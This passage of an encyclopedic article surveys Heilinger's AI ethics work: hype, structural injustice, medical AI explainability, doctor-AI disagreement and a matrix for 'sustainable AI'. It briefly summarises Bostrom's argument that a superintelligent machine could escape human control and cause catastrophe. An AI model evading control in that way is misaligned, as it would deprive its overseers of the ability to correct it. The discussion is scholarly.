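The objection still has some force, because Heilinger wants AI ethics to give "comprehensive" guidance for the development and use of AI. The more it covers, the more important it is to say who should do what. Otherwise, developers and politicians can each treat injustice involving AI as the other's responsibility.

### Has the warning about hype aged?

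Heilinger warned about hype in 2022, and AI has improved enormously since. O'Hara wrote in January 2026 that AI's capabilities had far exceeded what the public and even experts expected. If "hype" means predicting that AI will soon do impressive things, much of what sounded like hype in 2022 turned out to be right, and some of it was too cautious. Anyone who repeats the warning today has to say which claims are exaggerated.

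Other parts of the warning have lasted better. A company can still exaggerate what a particular product does, even when AI in general is very capable. Heilinger's description of AI as ubiquitous infrastructure is more accurate now than when he published it, because far more people and organisations depend on AI.

His claim about injustice applies to capable AI as well as weak AI. A hiring program can treat applicants unfairly because it works badly or because it serves an unfair purpose very well. More capable systems give more power to whoever controls them, so progress in AI makes this part of his argument more important.

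Opposition to hype could, however, discourage people from thinking ahead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* addresses the charge that ethical work on future AI feeds the hype and distracts from present harms. It defends such work when it is modest about what anyone can know and limited to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. This defense is compatible with Heilinger's position, since someone can reject exaggerated advertising and still prepare for large changes.

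### Long-term risk

Heilinger also cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known philosophical book on the long-term dangers of AI. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than humans could be very hard to control and might cause a catastrophe. The citation does not show whether Heilinger agrees, and he does not list superintelligence among the paper's topics in his summary.

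Heilinger's criticism of hype does not show whether he takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. Some critics of hype think that talk of superintelligence is part of it, while others dislike exaggerated marketing but still take the danger seriously. He also may not share Mühlhoff's position. Mühlhoff says that an ambitious ethics of AI should not care about the "value alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act on human values, as it applies to the systems themselves. He would instead use regulation to align the companies that build them. Heilinger's emphasis on background injustice fits well with regulating companies, but it does not commit him to neglecting the behaviour of the systems.

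## What did he argue with Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel about medical AI and sustainability?

Between March 2022 and February 2023, Heilinger published three journal papers with Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, his colleagues in Aachen. Two are about AI that helps doctors make diagnoses, and the third is about when anyone is entitled to call AI "sustainable".

Nagel heads the Chair of Applied Ethics and has a background in cognitive science and philosophy. Her group studies how neuroscience, AI and data science affect people's understanding of themselves and of moral values, according to an author's note at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Kempt is a research associate and lecturer in applied ethics, according to his entry in the RWTH Aachen directory, *Hendrik Kempt M.A.* According to the author's note to his *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI*, he earlier spent time at two American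 universities, and he edited a collection on philosophy and the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*.

Kempt wrote the main parts of the paper on explainability, and Heilinger and Nagel commented on all of it, so it is less Heilinger's own work than his critique of AI ethics is. He is first author on the sustainability paper, which returns to his earlier theme of structural injustice.

### Does medical AI need a higher standard than doctors?

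Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the people who rely on an AI system the reasons for its output. Many diagnostic systems learn from large numbers of past cases, and even their developers can rarely say exactly why a system classified a particular scan as cancer. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making* (2022), Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel ask whether medical AI should have to meet a higher standard of explanation than doctors do.

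They begin with four benefits that people expect from explainability:

- Experts ought to understand their tools. If an oracle always gave the right diagnosis, nobody would have a practical need to know how it worked, but people would still want to know.
- Understanding a system helps people find its errors and adapt it to new conditions. Something as minor as indoor lighting can upset eye-scanning software that worked in the laboratory.
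- Patients need some understanding of a decision to give informed consent, and doctors need it to take responsibility.
- The public can debate a system, and look for racial or gender bias in it, only if people know what data its developers used and how they trained it.

Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel describe an "absolute" view, on which these benefits mean that AI has to be explainable no matter what. They defend a "relative" view, which accepts the same benefits but sets the standard for AI by how well anyone can explain the other ways of making the same decision.

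The main alternative is a doctor's judgment. Ideally, a doctor would deduce the diagnosis from known links between diseases and symptoms. In practice, doctors are short of time and often use heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some information to reach a decision faster. A doctor who has used one can explain why they looked for certain evidence, but cannot fully derive the diagnosis. Experience, tiredness and bias also affect the result. Hospitals accept this because the decisions are usually reliable. Demanding a complete causal explanation from AI would be a double standard, since hardly any doctor provides one.

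Kempt and his co-authors think that holding AI to a higher standard than doctors is justified, and that a higher standard is not a double standard if there is a good reason for it. Their reason is that a doctor chooses to use a rule of thumb and can drop it and order more tests, but may have no realistic way to do without an AI system, which often supplies the data from which the diagnosis starts. It would be unfair to hold doctors responsible for errors they could neither avoid nor detect.

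They want regulators to test AI systems before hospitals use them, much as regulators test drugs, so that doctors can meet this standard without studying computer science. Most doctors cannot explain how an MRI scanner works either. Regulators approve a drug mainly because trials have shown its effects and side effects, even if nobody fully understands its chemistry. A certified AI system would come with something like a package insert, stating how accurate and reliable it is.

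A machine might pass certification even if its results are of little use to a doctor or patient. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel therefore also require "interpretability", meaning that doctor and patient get information they can use to weigh risks and benefits. Interpretability alone is not enough either, because people can read almost anything into the behaviour of a machine they know nothing about.

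This division of labour is sensible, but the comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while an AI system may perform worse with different scanners, patients or even lighting, as the eye-scanning case shows. A certificate would have to state where the tests took place, and someone would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel also say that nobody would want to certify an AI system that is no better than human doctors. That is reasonable for a well-staffed hospital, but in a region with very few doctors, a system only as good as a doctor could save many lives.

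Kempt, Freyer and Nagel took up this problem later that year, without Heilinger, in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* (2022). Developers mostly design medical AI for places with plenty of experts, and the usual standards require it to be at least as explainable as those experts' decisions. Where experts are scarce, there is pressure to accept a lower standard so that people get at least some care. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel examine this pressure critically and defend a standard of "local relative explainability", which they consider ambitious and practicable. The follow-up addresses a gap in the first paper. If the right standard depends on the alternative, and the alternative is no doctor at all, poor regions could end up with worse technology.

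### What should a doctor do when the system disagrees?

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) published *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, a paper on conflicts between doctors and diagnostic systems, three weeks before the explainability paper appeared. They illustrate the possibilities with three patients whom a doctor examines for breast cancer using AI.

With the first patient, the doctor copies the record of earlier treatment incorrectly, and the system has it right. With the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in someone with no symptoms. In both cases, the doctor should go with whichever side made no error. With the third patient, the doctor finds no cancer and the system reports an early stage. Neither has made an obvious error, and the doctor can see how the system might have arrived at its result. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel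 call this a "meaningful disagreement".

They hold that the doctor should make the final decision, because only a human being can take responsibility for it. But they argue that the doctor must not dismiss a reasonable result from the AI without giving reasons, just as a doctor must not ignore a colleague's second opinion. They treat such conflicts as useful, and quote John Dewey at length on how conflict makes people think. Heilinger's interest in pragmatism probably explains this passage, which cites two of his earlier works.

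Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel want to protect doctors from two kinds of pressure. Doctors might stop proposing rare diagnoses for fear that the system will prove them wrong, or they might wait for the system's diagnosis and then accept it. At the end of the paper, however, they suggest that a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis deserves less blame if the system gave the same one, although the doctor is still responsible. That seems fair to the doctor, but it brings back some of the pressure, because doctors who expect less blame for shared errors have a reason to accept the system's diagnosis.

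Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) take a different view of such conflicts in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. They reject three general policies for doctors: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking another doctor. Kempt and Nagel had proposed the last of these in a paper they wrote without Heilinger.

Pozzi and her co-authors imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment. Asking a second doctor takes time and may only add a third opinion. Overruling the AI could mean missing a compromise, such as a short course of the drug. They think disagreements don't always have to end with one side winning, and that agreement can also be misleading, since both sides may be wrong.

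Heilinger and his co-authors avoid part of this criticism because they value disagreement and require the doctor to consider the system's result seriously. Their view of explanations is more open to criticism, because they consider a disagreement meaningful only if the doctor can understand how the system reached its diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues point to research that casts doubt on whether explanations improve users' understanding, and to signs that explanations can give users a false sense of justification. They suggest that evidence of a system's reliability may help a doctor more. That fits the explainability paper's case for certification better than it fits the account of meaningful disagreement.

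### What would make AI sustainable?

In the third paper, *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023) argue that companies and governments have strong reasons to apply the attractive word "sustainable" to AI, whether or not the word fits. The usual definition, from the Brundtland Report published by a United Nations commission in 1987, is that development is sustainable if it meets people's needs now without preventing future generations from meeting theirs.

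Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel start from a distinction by the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe. "AI for sustainability" means using AI to reach sustainable goals, such as protecting forests. "The sustainability of AI" concerns the technology itself, including the electricity it uses and the waste it creates. They divide each of these into an environmental and a social part. They leave out the economy, often called the third "pillar" of sustainability, because they think it matters only as a means to good lives in a healthy environment.

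The result is a matrix with four parts, shown here with examples from the paper:

| | Environmental | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** (how people make, run and discard the system) | Energy for training; toxic waste from old devices | Working conditions in cobalt mines; how companies obtain data |
| **Ends** (what people use the system for) | Counting trees from drone images; estimating biodiversity | Organising farming to prevent famine; wider access to good education |

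A system can do well in one part and badly in another. For example, a company could run its software entirely on wind power but use it to find new oil fields. Software that protects a forest could depend on badly paid workers who label its training data. No single part is therefore sufficient, and each is necessary as far as it applies, because serious harm in any of them would make the system unsustainable overall.

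A system that meets only some of the conditions has "thin" sustainability, while "thick" sustainability requires a positive result in every part that applies. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel recommend calling a system sustainable without qualification only if its sustainability is thick.

They worry that looser use of the word leads to ethics-washing, which means using ethical language or labels to make a harmful or unexamined practice look acceptable. Greenwashing is the environmental form. For instance, some researchers have proposed labels showing how much carbon dioxide was emitted in training an algorithm. Such a label could be accurate and still mislead buyers, because it doesn't show what the algorithm is for. The social form includes advertising a product as good for equality when it deepens existing divisions.

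Good ends can also conflict. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel imagine an AI system for protecting biodiversity that recommends moving people out of places where they have long lived. They use this case to criticise a well-known study by Ricardo Vinuesa and others, which estimated that AI could help achieve 82% of the UN's social goals for sustainable development and an even larger share of the environmental ones. Counting goals this way does not show what happens when progress on one sets back another.

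### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency does not always reduce total energy use. If a process needs less energy, it usually becomes cheaper, and people then tend to do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect.

Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel give the example of software that adjusts a car engine to the driver's habits and the state of the road. If the software cuts the fuel needed per kilometre by 20%, but people drive 10% further because driving is cheaper, total fuel use falls by only 12%. If they drive 25% further, the saving disappears, and if they drive further still, total fuel use rises.

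The same can happen with AI. If each system needs less energy but companies build and run many more of them, total consumption may rise. Heilinger and colleagues conclude that growth will eventually cancel any gains from efficiency, but they do not estimate how large the rebound effect is for AI. Their conclusion is much stronger than the rebound effect alone supports, because many rebounds cancel only part of the savings.

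### A large language model in four parts

Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel show how the matrix works by applying it to a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. They take the case from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others that compared such models to "stochastic parrots".

The model does badly as an environmental means because training it uses a lot of energy and causes considerable greenhouse gas emissions. It is neutral at best as an environmental end, since it is unclear how it would help the environment.

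The model's social aims are disputed. The developers filtered the training text to keep the model from making sexist, pornographic or racist comments. They could say this makes it safe to use in all kinds of conversation. Critics replied that such filters also remove the language of some subcultures from the model.

On social means, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel ask where Google got the training data. They also cite Gebru's departure from Google in a dispute over the 2021 paper as evidence that the company was far from socially sustainable. The social part of the test is therefore wide enough to include how a company treats a critic. Such treatment is a fair reason to distrust the company, but it is not clear that it should count against a particular language model. Anyone who applies the matrix has to decide how much of a company's conduct to consider when judging its product.

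The language model fails the test overall. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel score it as neutral on environmental ends, but they could have said that this part of the test does not apply to it. That part presumably does not apply to a tool for reading X-rays, which has no environmental purpose. They need a clearer rule for when a part applies, because otherwise a useful medical tool could fail for not helping the climate.

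These judgments date from early 2023, when Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel also wrote that AI had contributed little to any country's goals for sustainable development. AI has become far more capable since, so the part of the matrix about ends would need a new assessment. An announcement for a September 2026 workshop, the University of Münster's *AIM for Sustainability*, describes AI as an increasingly important tool for analysing environmental systems, improving infrastructure and managing natural resources. Better results in these areas would still leave the questions about means open, since a more useful system can run on coal power.

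### Could anything pass?

One objection is that almost nothing could pass such a strict test. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel consider a version of it. Suppose engineers reduce the energy a system needs without making anything else worse, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The objection is that we should welcome this change and call the system sustainable.

They answer that sustainability should remain an ambitious goal, and that calling an unsustainable thing sustainable only helps those who want to ethics-wash it. They would keep the strict definition even if no existing AI system met it. This is a good reply about how to use the word, since someone can welcome a more efficient data centre without calling it sustainable.

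The two labels are less helpful to people who have to choose between systems. If a hospital is comparing two systems that both have only thin sustainability, the label doesn't show which is better, even though one might narrowly miss a single condition while the other fails three. A company with no realistic chance of earning the better label also has little reason to try. The matrix is more useful here because a buyer can use it to compare the systems part by part.

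In a master's thesis on sustainable AI in Germany, Rapha (2025) describes the attempt to meet ecological, social and economic aims together as a "trilemma". Heilinger and his co-authors also expect trade-offs on the way to thick sustainability, but they refuse to call the intermediate stages sustainable.

### Does economic growth rule it out?

At the end of the paper, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel suggest that sustainable AI may be impossible in an economy that depends on permanent growth. They argue that production cannot grow forever on a finite Earth because it needs materials and energy and creates waste. More efficient AI would only delay the moment when humanity exceeds the planet's limits. They write that AI can perhaps do its good work only if societies also curb their use of resources and their economic growth.

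The argument assumes that a growing economy has to use more resources, which is disputed. Supporters of "green growth" believe that economies can grow while using fewer resources, for example by switching to clean energy and selling more services. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel mention this position but do not examine the evidence for it. Their argument is also not specific to AI, since it would apply equally to bicycles and solar panels.

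It also causes a problem for their own definition. Thick sustainability was supposed to justify the overall verdict, but they write that under present conditions "even 'thick' sustainable AI is unlikely to be truly sustainable". The problem arises because the matrix assesses one system at a time, while growth concerns how many systems people build and use. A complete test would also need a condition on the total amount of AI built and used, which no single developer could meet alone.

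Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel doubt that sustainable AI will come soon without large economic, political and social reforms, though they do not rule it out and take no position on any particular technology. Their view resembles the one in *Cosmopolitan Responsibility* that only institutional reform can end structural injustice.

### The debate since 2023

Researchers still use both meanings of "sustainable AI". The announcement for the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab's *Sustainable AI Conference 2025* used the term for both AI applications that promote sustainability and the harm those applications do. For CHI 2026, a large conference on how people use computers, Panagiotidou and Bremer (2026) and their co-organisers planned a workshop on reducing AI's environmental impact with methods that go beyond "solutionist narratives". Heilinger and his co-authors had similarly criticised the belief that technology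 alone can solve social and environmental problems.

AI's use of electricity and hardware has become a more urgent concern. RESET, an online platform on technology and sustainability, reports that some regions with many data centres are running out of electricity, and that the rapid turnover of AI hardware adds to electronic waste. It also stresses that the impact depends on how people design and use AI, a view that leaves more room for improvement within the present economy than the 2023 paper does.

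Others are closer to Heilinger's scepticism. In *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, Rehak (2024) treats calls for ecological sustainability as calls to protect human life and democratic societies. This links environmental and social questions much as the matrix does. Rehak's employer, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, has observed that the promises of sustainable AI rest largely on stories about efficiency and progress.

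Heilinger has kept working on the subject since leaving Aachen, through the WAWAIS workshops with Kempt and Mosayebi. Witten/Herdecke University describes the workshops as regular and critical, but its page on Heilinger does not list their dates or individual themes.
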